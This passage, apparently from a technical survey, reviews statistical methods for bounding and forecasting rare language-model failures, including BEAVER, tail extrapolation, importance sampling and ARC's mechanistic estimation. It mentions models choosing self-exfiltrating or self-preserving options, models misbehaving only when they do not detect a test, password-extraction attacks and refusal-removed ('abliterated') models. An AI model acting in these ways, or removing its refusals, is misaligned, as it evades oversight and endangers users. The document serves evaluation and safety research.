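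### BEAVER: sound limits on both sides

A program can also find a sound upper limit by looking for acceptable answers. If it has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 58%, the elicitation probability cannot be above 42%. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to bound the elicitation probability from both sides.

Their program always takes the most probable unresolved branch. If the answer is complete, the grader labels it. If not, one run of the network (a forward pass) gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which become new branches. In their toy example, a model has to write a command that lists files, and the grader rejects commands that, for example, delete files. After eight forward passes, the program has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 58% and an unacceptable one with a probability of 9%. The remaining 33% is unresolved,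 so the elicitation probability is between 9% and 42%.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one branch per forward pass can resolve every branch above a chosen probability in fewer passes than theirs. Their method needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they reach only through a company's interface.

The BEAVER paper calls a prompt risky if its elicitation probability is above 10%. If the limits are on either side of 10%, as in the toy example, the prompt remains unclassified. The paper tests five open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three target behaviours: giving out an email address from the leaked Enron archive, writing insecure code, and writing toxic text. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling program did, using less than a quarter of the forward passes.

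This comparison understates what sampling can do. Its sampling program also had to produce sound bounds, so it gained nothing when the same answer came up twice, and each new answer counted only for its own small probability. Ordinary statistical sampling counts every answer, including repeats. On Gemma-3-12B, for example, toxic answers had at least 68% of the probability on the average toxicity prompt. If seven out of ten sampled answers are toxic, the 95% lower confidence limit is 39%, far above the 10% threshold. BEAVER's bounds are certain rather than 95% confident, but only for short answers. Wadhwa and colleagues capped answers at 16 or 32 tokens, and at least 40% of the insecure-code prompts still remained undecided on every model. Sampling works just as well on an answer of 10,000 tokens, although each test takes more compute.

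They also checked whether reading a model's reasoning can replace computing a bound on its answers. For two reasoning models, they looked at cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the grader. The final answer was still certified risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line, which the final answer then included.

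### From 300 prompts to a share of all prompts

To say something about more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues combined BEAVER with ordinary sampling. For each behaviour they built a population of 4,096 to 10,000 prompts by pairing basic requests with instructions that push the model to misbehave. They drew 300 at random, counted how many BEAVER certified as risky, and computed the exact interval. The table gives the lower limit on the share of risky prompts, at 95% and then at 99% confidence:

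| Model | Leaked addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% / 43.4% | 29.0% / 27.4% | 13.8% / 12.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6% / 40.8% | 33.4% / 31.8% | 90.3% / 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% / 46.4% | 34.4% / 32.8% | 83.0% / 81.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5% / 44.8% | 27.1% / 25.5% | 25.8% / 24.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5% / 42.8% | 45.9% / 44.1% | 89.5% / 88.3% |

Raising the confidence level loosens the bound by less than two percentage points here. The shares are high partly because every prompt was adversarial, so they are not failure rates for ordinary users.

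Only the lower limits apply to the true share of risky prompts, because open prompts count as not risky. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, 103 prompts were risky, 54 were safe and 143 were open. If all the open prompts were risky, the number of risky prompts would be 246. Allowing for this and for sampling error, the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 86%.

### What widens an honest interval

The 300 leaked-address prompts came from only 50 basic requests, and all the added instructions were variations on one invented persona. This doesn't affect conclusions about the population that Wadhwa and colleagues defined, since they drew from it at random, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to generalise to other requests. NIST makes the same distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on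 the larger set of similar questions that the fixed set represents. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

When test items come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 300 prompts from 50 requests, m is about 6. If the outcome depended entirely on the basic request, ρ would be 1, and the 300 prompts would give no more information than 50 independent ones. Qwen3-4B's lower limit for leaked addresses would then drop from 45% to roughly 36%. For such cases, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this effect from the data.

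Asking each question many times only partly helps. With Q questions and r attempts at each, the variance is

(B + W/r) / Q

where B is the variance between questions and W is the variance between attempts at the same question. Extra attempts shrink the second term, but only more questions shrink the first. NIST also fitted a statistical model to 22 language models on three benchmarks, estimating a difficulty for each question and an ability for each language model. This gave narrower intervals, at the cost of more assumptions, some of which testers can check. It would probably help less with rare failures, because most questions would have no failures from which to estimate anything.

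Checking the data repeatedly also makes a false claim more likely. Suppose a team wants to show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses, when in fact it fails exactly that often. The team will claim success if 2,995 tests produce no failures. If there is a failure, it will continue to about 4,740 tests and allow one failure in total, then to about 6,300 and allow two, then to about 7,750 and allow three. Each rule has a 5% chance of producing a false claim if the team uses it alone, but using all four in sequence raises that chance to about 11%.

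The team can avoid this by fixing the number of tests in advance, as Wadhwa and colleagues did with their 300 prompts. It can also divide the 5% among the four looks, but a clean run then has to last about 4,380 tests instead of 2,995. A team that bounds twenty behaviours at once needs a similar correction if it wants 95% confidence that all twenty bounds hold, which raises the ceiling after a clean run from 3/n to about 6/n. BEAVER's limits for a single prompt need no correction because they hold after every step and only get closer together, so the user can stop at any point.

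Small samples give wide intervals even when testers do everything else right. If a system completes 20 runs of a long task without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 14%. Once some tests have failed, halving the width of the interval generally takes about four times as many tests.

Official guidance has begun to cover some of this. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, published a draft for public comment, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Executive Gov, a trade publication, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. In July, nine countries and the European Union issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation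 and Science. It advises evaluators to check that they have enough test items and to compare automated grading with human judgement on a representative sample. But it mostly covers what models can do, and it explicitly excludes evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which failure-rate forecasts need.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose a grader flags 20 of 10,000 transcripts. The obvious estimate of the failure rate is 0.2%, but some flags may be false alarms and some failures may have gone unflagged. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts that the grader flags, and its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the relation between these quantities:

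flag rate = sensitivity × failure rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − failure rate)

Solving for the failure rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

failure rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% and the sensitivity is 80%, the estimated failure rate is (0.002 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001), or about 0.125%. The expected number of real failures in the 10,000 transcripts is then about 12.5, of which the grader flags about 10 and misses about 2.5. The other 10 flags are false alarms.

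The margin around 0.125% is wide. Even if the grader's error rates were known exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.24%. In practice, those rates are estimates from human-labelled transcripts, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an interval that covers both sources of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, uses another method. Its calculation redraws the papers and the grader's error rates at random 10,000 times, applies the correction each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Redrawing whole papers also accounts for the clustering.

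Suppose the 0.1% came from 5 false alarms in 5,000 harmless transcripts, and the 80% from 40 flags on 50 known failures. Redrawing these two counts as well as the flags widens the interval to between zero and about 0.28%, so the testers can no longer rule out that all 20 flags were false alarms. Nearly all the widening comes from the false-alarm rate, so further labelling should go to harmless transcripts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* includes a procedure for dividing the labelling effort this way.

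With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible failure rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue, one of the grader's error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction is also unstable when the grader is poor at telling failures from harmless cases, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

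A grader's error rates on one set of cases may not hold on another. The grader in the recommender study was wrong on 2% of items from a film catalogue and 22% of items from Amazon. A developer who reuses last year's error rates for a new model assumes that the grader recognises the new model's failures as reliably as the old model's.

A grader that misses many failures is particularly misleading when it flags nothing. After 10,000 unflagged transcripts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 300 per million if the grader catches every failure, 375 if it catches 80%, and 1,500 if it catches 20%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader that catches about 20% of failures by AI agents that handle transactions, and concluded that a flag rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate.

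Sensitivity is also the harder of the two error rates to measure, because testers need real failures. At a failure rate of 0.125%, people would have to read about 40,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 50 failures. Writing or provoking failures takes much less work, but these may be easier to spot than those that occur in use, in which case the grader's sensitivity would look higher than it is.

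## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

To put an upper limit of one in ten million on a failure rate by plain sampling, developers need about 30 million tests without a failure. If they cannot run that many, they have to estimate the rate of failures they have never seen, and the method depends on why the failure is rare. A model may fail every time on a query that almost nobody sends, or once in ten million answers to a common query. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) sorts recent methods roughly this way.

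Forecasters mostly handle rare queries by extrapolating from the most dangerous queries they tested to worse ones they have not tried. They usually handle rare answers by altering the model so that it fails more often, then correcting their estimate for the alteration.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly get a harmless answer in a test, but the probability itself still carries information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that information in four steps:

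1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of one in a million scores −2.63, one half scores 0.37, and 99% scores 4.60. The scores have no upper limit, so a forecast made in scores never converts back to a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
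4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, which is ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability. (The original paper prints this formula with the wrong sign on b.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records. For a broad range of distributions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of queries above a given score falls by the same factor with each equal increase in score.

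Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that one in a hundred has an elicitation probability p above 10^−6 and one in a thousand has one above 10^−4. As queries become ten times rarer, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If this trend continues, one query in 10,000 would fail more than 0.2% of the time, and one in 100,000 more than 1.7%. So although the worst query in the tests fails once in 10,000 tries, a deployment with 100,000 queries should include one that fails about once in 60.

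The forecast is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set. If the top query had come out at 10^−5 instead, the same calculation would give 0.03% for a deployment of 100,000 queries, and if it had come out at 10^−3, the calculation would give 18%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it remains.

They use the line to forecast the elicitation probability of the most dangerous query, the share of queries above some danger threshold such as 50%, and the probability of at least one failure when the model answers every query once. This last probability can be high even if no single query is dangerous. With 100,000 queries that each carry a risk of 1 in 100,000, it is 63%.

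### The errors on held-out queries

Jones and colleagues tested the method on misuse with queries asking how to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote the queries. They made each forecast from between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and checked it against up to 90,000 others, so the longest extrapolation was 900-fold. They usually measured the probability of one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, because a single forward pass gives it exactly.

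Another set of tests concerned 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular application. The question was how likely each one made Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating option on multiple-choice questions. (Self-exfiltration means moving its own weights or important data elsewhere.)

Jones and colleagues report average errors in powers of ten, which the table gives as factors. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

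| Quantity forecast | Line through top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: most dangerous query | 50 | 250 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 320 |
| Misaligned choices: most dangerous system prompt | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above 50% | 11 | 13,000 |

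A typical error of a factor of 50 is still informative because the true values ranged over dozens of orders of magnitude. About 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of those that used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. Forecasts from the line were too low 34% of the time, and those from the bell curve were too low 72% of the time.

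The probability of one fixed sentence is only a stand-in for the probability of a harmful answer, since a model can phrase the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted those containing a key word. The forecasts for the most dangerous query were off by a factor of about 1.5, or 17 percentage points. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether any query would fail more than half the time.

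These results are good evidence that the extrapolation works when test and deployment queries come from the same generator, as they did in all of these experiments. Jones and colleagues expect it to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. Going from 1,000 test queries to billions would be at least a million-fold extrapolation, about a thousand times larger than any they checked for the most dangerous query.

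### When the straight line misleads

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) derives the sources of this method's errors mathematically. The method relies on the assumptions that the line stays straight beyond the highest scores in the test set and that the test set is representative enough to reveal the line.

The forecast is too high if dangerous queries become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly. Schwarzer and Niekum measured several quantities in a million real chatbot conversations, including response length and toxicity. The shape of the tail varied greatly between quantities and with sample size, so no single correction would work for all of them.

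When both assumptions hold, the method tends to forecast too high for almost any sample size a developer would choose. This is the safer direction to err in, and it fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that only a third of their forecasts were underestimates. But the forecast estimates the level that one query in n exceeds on average, not an upper limit. Even if it is exactly right, the worst of n queries will exceed it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%.

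The more dangerous error occurs when the test set misses a separate group of queries. Schwarzer and Niekum constructed an example using small maze-like grids, 0.15% of which were full of traps. A test set of 100 grids misses all of the trap-filled ones 86% of the time, whereas a deployment of 2,000 contains three on average. They also tested a language model that had to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderate attempts to extract it, and a few were attack strings that a program had optimised. In one illustration, the forecast was that the worst prompt would extract the password 35% of the time, but it did so 93% of the time.

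To make a model's failures easier to extrapolate, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune it to minimise the forecast error. But a model can also become predictable by getting worse. In their illustration, the forecast and actual leak probabilities were both about 98% after training. In the main experiments, they therefore blocked training signals that would raise the risk on any query. The worst leak probability then fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning against leaks. The squared forecast error (measured on a logarithmic scale) fell about 60-fold, compared with less than 20-fold for ordinary fine-tuning.

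The model in that experiment had only 0.6 billion parameters, and its training prompts included the same kinds of attack as the test prompts, with different passwords. The training should help when a known kind of attack is missing from a test set, but there is no reason to expect it to help with a kind nobody has thought of.

Eshra and colleagues avoid extrapolation by searching for dangerous queries in stages and tracking how rare they are. Their program draws random prompts, keeps the tenth with the worst responses, and generates variations on them whose responses are at least as bad. It then keeps the worst tenth of this new set and repeats the process. If 30% of the prompts fail after three rounds, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely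 long answers.

This only works if responses can be scored by degree. It's easy to see that an answer is getting longer, but there may be no sign that a model is close to leaking a secret. The search also needs an exact rule for generating prompts. Eshra and colleagues turn random numbers into strings of tokens, and warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

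### Importance sampling

Some failures are rare only because the model seldom picks the tokens that lead to them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token. With random sampling and 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

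Importance sampling estimates such probabilities with fewer answers. Testers draw k answers from an altered model that misbehaves often, and they weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered model:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the harmful answers x

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered model does. Testers who can read the models' token probabilities can calculate both exactly.

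Suppose a query has only two harmful answers. The original model gives answer A once in 100,000 tries and answer B nine times in 100,000, so its elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000. The altered model gives A 5% of the time and B 45% of the time. Dividing each answer's original probability by its altered one gives both a weight of 0.0002. Out of 100 answers from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 10% of the true value. Sampling the original model directly would take a million answers to be as precise.

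Now suppose the alteration makes A common but leaves B rare, so that the altered model gives A half the time and B once in 100,000 tries. In 100 answers, B almost never appears, and the estimate comes out at about 1 in 100,000, ten times too low. The error margin would look small, because every harmful answer in the sample has the same weight. In about one in a thousand repetitions, B does appear, and its weight of 9 raises the estimate to 9%. The method is unbiased, meaning that its average over endless repetitions is correct, but here only because a few enormous overestimates balance many underestimates. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage.

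### Choosing the altered model

The ideal altered model would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model gives them. Nobody can build it without already knowing those answers and their probabilities, so Angell and colleagues approximate it. Like Nazeri and colleagues, they find a direction in the model's activations associated with harmful text, but they add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. They can adjust the size of the multiple, how much of the original model's token probabilities to mix in at each step, and how many tokens to write before switching to the original model. A small multiple produces too few harmful answers, and a large one produces answers that the original would hardly ever give, which makes the weights very uneven.

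The researchers choose the settings by generating answers under many random combinations for a tenth of the queries. They then select the combination that makes the harmful answers most probable, giving more weight to answers the original model was more likely to give. This white-box method uses the same settings for all the queries.

Estimates from 1,000 answers per query by the altered model mostly agreed with those from 10,000 answers by the original. Angell and colleagues estimate that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers overall, and report that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also tested two models on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, with 20 questions for each. The reduction was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer. These reductions are far smaller than the 10,000-fold reduction in the idealised example.

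The reference figures for the check were rough. If a query produces 10 harmful answers out of 10,000, the exact 95% interval runs from about 5 to 18 per 10,000. The check also left out queries for which the original model gave no harmful answer in 10,000 tries. It therefore provides little evidence about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, although the method produces much smaller estimates, including one of 5 × 10^−12 for a request to the model Phi-4.

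Their most worrying result came from having another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. A very low estimate for one query may therefore be almost useless for predicting how the model will respond to the same request in different words.

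Angell and colleagues therefore use their estimates to forecast the risk from unseen queries, as Jones and colleagues do, but their probability covers every harmful phrasing instead of one fixed sentence. They estimated the risk for 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests and accurately predicted how dangerous the worst of the other 70% would be. This test was much easier than forecasting for a real deployment. The second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and because the split was random, most of its requests would have had close paraphrases in the first.

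### Rarer events and larger savings

Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful answers to build and tune their altered model, which are hard to get when the failure is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues instead adjust the model's weights to raise a score that stands in for the event, and adjust them less strongly when the importance weights become too uneven. They tested this on two small models with more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities below 10^−7, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation used for training. With 128 answers per estimate from the smaller model, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability.

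This is the best evidence that importance sampling can estimate the probability of events far too rare for testers to observe directly. But Yang and colleagues had to choose events whose true probabilities they could check, and checking is much harder for something like "gives usable instructions for a weapon".

In a 2026 forum post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri claim a 30-fold reduction in the number of rollouts (complete runs of the model) needed. They use an "abliterated" copy of the model Qwen 3 4B, which lacks the internal direction that produces refusals. They blend its token scores with the original model's in varying proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original's share increases, so they extend the line to the original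 model. For example, if a blend with 60% of the original complies 10% of the time and one with 70% complies 1% of the time, the line gives a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original.

The 30-fold figure measures something different from the savings Angell and colleagues report. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts on which the model never complied in 100 rollouts, and tested how well each method separated those where it complied at least once in 100,000 rollouts from those where it never did. A method can rank prompts well and still get every probability wrong by the same factor. Their method also did better than importance sampling, but the version they compared it with drew answers straight from the abliterated model, without the mixing and tuning that Angell and colleagues use. Pernice and Aranguri note that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

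*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses techniques from physics to study a very small model that writes children's stories. The rare event is a story that is unusually hard to read. A program cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours harder text. It repeats this hundreds of thousands of times with rules of different strengths, then combines the samples in a way that removes the bias towards harder text.

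According to the conference's lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generations were enough to study stories with properties estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion. Nobody can check that estimate by direct sampling, which would take far more than the 4.2 million stories that Dorman and colleagues sampled directly. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it found none. Both results could be right, because readability changes gradually and each rewrite can bring a story slightly closer to the target, while many failures can't be approached in small steps.

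*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) adapts another technique from physics. The technique runs many simulations side by side and splits those that approach the rare outcome into copies, which share the original's statistical weight. The language-model version requires no training and doesn't change how the model generates text.

LASER, a tool from OpenAI, combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating. This should find failures faster, but the share of failures among the selected conversations is not the failure rate among all conversations. To estimate that rate, testers would have to know how likely each conversation was to be selected and weight it accordingly, as in importance sampling.

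### From the visible tail to the unseen tail

All these extrapolations depend on unseen failures arising in the same way as the failures, or near-failures, that testers can observe. When they do, the results on held-out queries suggest that the forecasts are useful, usually to within about a factor of ten. Similarly, a record of ordinary floods can give a reasonable estimate of a hundred-year flood, but it can't be used to predict whether a dam upstream will burst, because that has a different cause.

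If one query in 5,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model fail every time, the developer's 1,000 test queries have an 82% chance of including none like it. The developer would then still forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries fails 1.7% of the time, when about 20 of them would fail every time. Fitting a better curve would not help, because the other queries contain no trace of the phrase's effect. A model that misbehaves only when it does not detect a test would produce the same kind of error. Some researchers hope to find such mechanisms inside the network, and *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compares one method of that kind with importance sampling.

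The methods for rare answers have the same weakness. Suppose the original model in the blending example can also fail in a separate way, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 regardless of how much of the abliterated model is mixed in. A few hundred rollouts would almost certainly not reveal this failure, and the forecast of 1 in 100,000 would be about eleven times too low.

Users can also invalidate a forecast by sharing queries that cause failures. If someone posts a query that fails once in 50 tries and others send it 200 times, the probability of at least one failure is 98%, however rare the query was before. Jones and colleagues did not test for such changes. They suggest recalculating the forecast during deployment, which would catch gradual changes but might be too slow for a query that spreads in an afternoon.

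Changes to the model or its settings are easier to handle, because the developer knows when they happen and can remeasure the elicitation probabilities.

### What the reported errors guarantee

Jones and colleagues report their forecasts' track record on queries from the same source, but give no error margin for an individual forecast. Yang and colleagues report figures for repeated estimates of events whose probabilities they already knew. Dorman and colleagues attach an interval to each estimate using the bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on random redraws of the samples already collected. But a failure absent from those samples is also absent from every redraw, so the interval cannot account for it.

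Evaluators must also choose how to average the errors. An average on a logarithmic scale penalises an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high equally, and it becomes infinite if any estimate is zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) propose a score that stays finite and lets the user penalise underestimates more heavily. In their experiments, using this score changed which methods ranked best, favouring those that tend to overestimate.

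A guarantee that holds for any shape of tail is much weaker than the forecasts. If none of 1,000 test queries always fails, the 95% upper limit on the share of queries that always fail is 3 in 1,000, so a deployment of 100,000 queries could contain 300 of them. Fitting a line to the other scores lowers that limit only if the developer also assumes that no separate mechanism makes some queries always fail.

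For importance sampling, testers can get a comparable guarantee by flipping a coin before each answer and using the original model if it lands heads. No weight can then exceed 2. If a given kind of harmful answer never appears in 1,000 draws, the 95% upper limit on its probability is 6 in 1,000, twice the limit from plain sampling. Mixing the two models equally at every token, instead of once per answer, gives much less protection because the maximum weight doubles with each token, reaching about 10^30 after 100 tokens.

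## The case for using the network's internals

If a rare phrase makes a model fail every time, tests that don't include the phrase won't reveal the problem, but the weights that produce the failure are already in the network. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Alignment Research Center (ARC), 2024) therefore proposed estimating the probability of a rare failure from the network itself, without first finding an input that causes it.

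Testers cannot trigger some failures on purpose. For example, a model might fail only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody knows how to factor in practice. But the network must somehow check the factors, for instance by multiplying them and comparing the result with RSA-2048, and in principle someone could find that calculation in the weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives this as an example of a failure that training should be able to fix even though nobody can produce the input.

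ARC imagines a catastrophe detector, a program that labels each of the model's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The failure rate is the average label over the input distribution. In ARC's example, the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, so the failure rate is 1 in 10^18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while estimating the failure rate directly would take about 10^18.

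### Presuming independence

Analysts can rarely prove that two events inside a network are independent. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose presuming independence until someone finds a reason not to. They call an algorithm that works this way a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. A further argument can change that guess, whereas a correct proof stays correct whatever else people learn.

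Suppose a model leaks a password only when two internal signals fire together, and each fires on 1 input in 1,000. With no known connection between them, the estimate is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million

Someone then examines the weights and finds that both signals depend on the same earlier neuron, which is active on 1 input in 500. When it is active, each signal fires half the time. When it is inactive, neither ever fires. Each signal still fires on 1 input in 1,000 overall, but the estimate for both together is now 500 times higher:

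1/500 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1 in 2,000

The general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is how much more often the signals fire together than they would if they were independent. In this example the correlation is about 0.5, and the covariance makes up almost the whole probability. Even a correlation of 0.01 would raise the estimate from 1 to 11 in a million.

The new estimate still depends on the assumption that the two signals fire independently while the neuron is active. If the analyst later finds that exactly one signal fires each time the neuron is active, the estimate drops to zero.

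### Passing the estimate through the layers

A network has far too many neurons for anyone to do this by hand. An algorithm called covariance propagation does it for all of them, one layer at a time:

1. It starts with the means and covariances of the inputs.
2. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. The mean of the sum is the same weighted sum of the input means. With two inputs, the variance is w₁²Var(X₁) + w₂²Var(X₂) + 2w₁w₂Cov(X₁, X₂), and the covariance between two neurons follows from a similar formula.
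3. The neuron then applies an activation function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The algorithm assumes that the sums follow bell curves and calculates their means and covariances after ReLU. For example, a sum with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a mean of about 0.4 afterwards.
4. The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the output.

The sums do not follow bell curves exactly, so errors build up. More detailed versions also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how the neurons' joint behaviour departs from a bell curve. For example, three neurons can be related in a way that does not show up in any pair of them.

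ARC calls such methods mechanistic because they deduce the average from the network's structure. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a function of n-bit inputs has an average of 0, but the function outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. ARC's estimator should return 100/2^n, because it has no structural reason to treat the other inputs like those 100. If the function does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation for this exists. The estimator can't output 1 without that explanation, which is a real disadvantage compared with sampling.

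### The 2024 test on small language models

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC compared methods of this kind with importance sampling in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They gave a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) inputs from a precisely defined distribution and had it always output its most probable next token. The task was to estimate how often the model would output a particular token that it almost never chose.

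The importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that led to the rare token. Activation extrapolation instead fitted a probability distribution to the model's logits, the scores it uses to rank possible tokens, and extended that distribution to the rare event.

One version of activation extrapolation, described in the slides *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, relies directly on the presumption of independence. It records the logits for n inputs and splits each set into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. It then pairs every part along that direction with every remainder and counts how many of the n² combinations would give the rare token the highest logit. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, so the method can estimate probabilities far below 1 in 1,000. But if the two parts are not independent, some of those combinations never occur in the real model, and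 the estimate can be badly wrong.

Importance sampling performed best in ARC's own comparison, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But importance sampling works by searching for bad inputs, which would not help with a failure like the RSA-2048 one.

The comparison's error measure also had a weakness. Wu and Hilton handled estimates of zero with an adjustment that requires knowing the true probabilities, as Parulekar and Liu point out, so someone forecasting an unknown risk could not use it.

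### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC has since made sampling the standard that its methods must meet. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling in about the same running time. To rule out explanations that simply state the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

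The conjecture is based on the idea that if a network's average output differs from the naive estimate by more than chance allows, something in its structure must cause the difference. For networks in general, ARC aims only to match sampling, because some of a network's behaviour may be effectively random, in which case no method works much better than trying inputs. It expects to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure.

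In 2025 ARC reported mechanistic algorithms that competed with sampling on several simpler problems, such as estimating how often a random point satisfies a list of random inequalities. Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a stack of layers in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer. The MLPs they tested had random weights, 4 to 256 neurons per layer, and 2 to 12 hidden layers.

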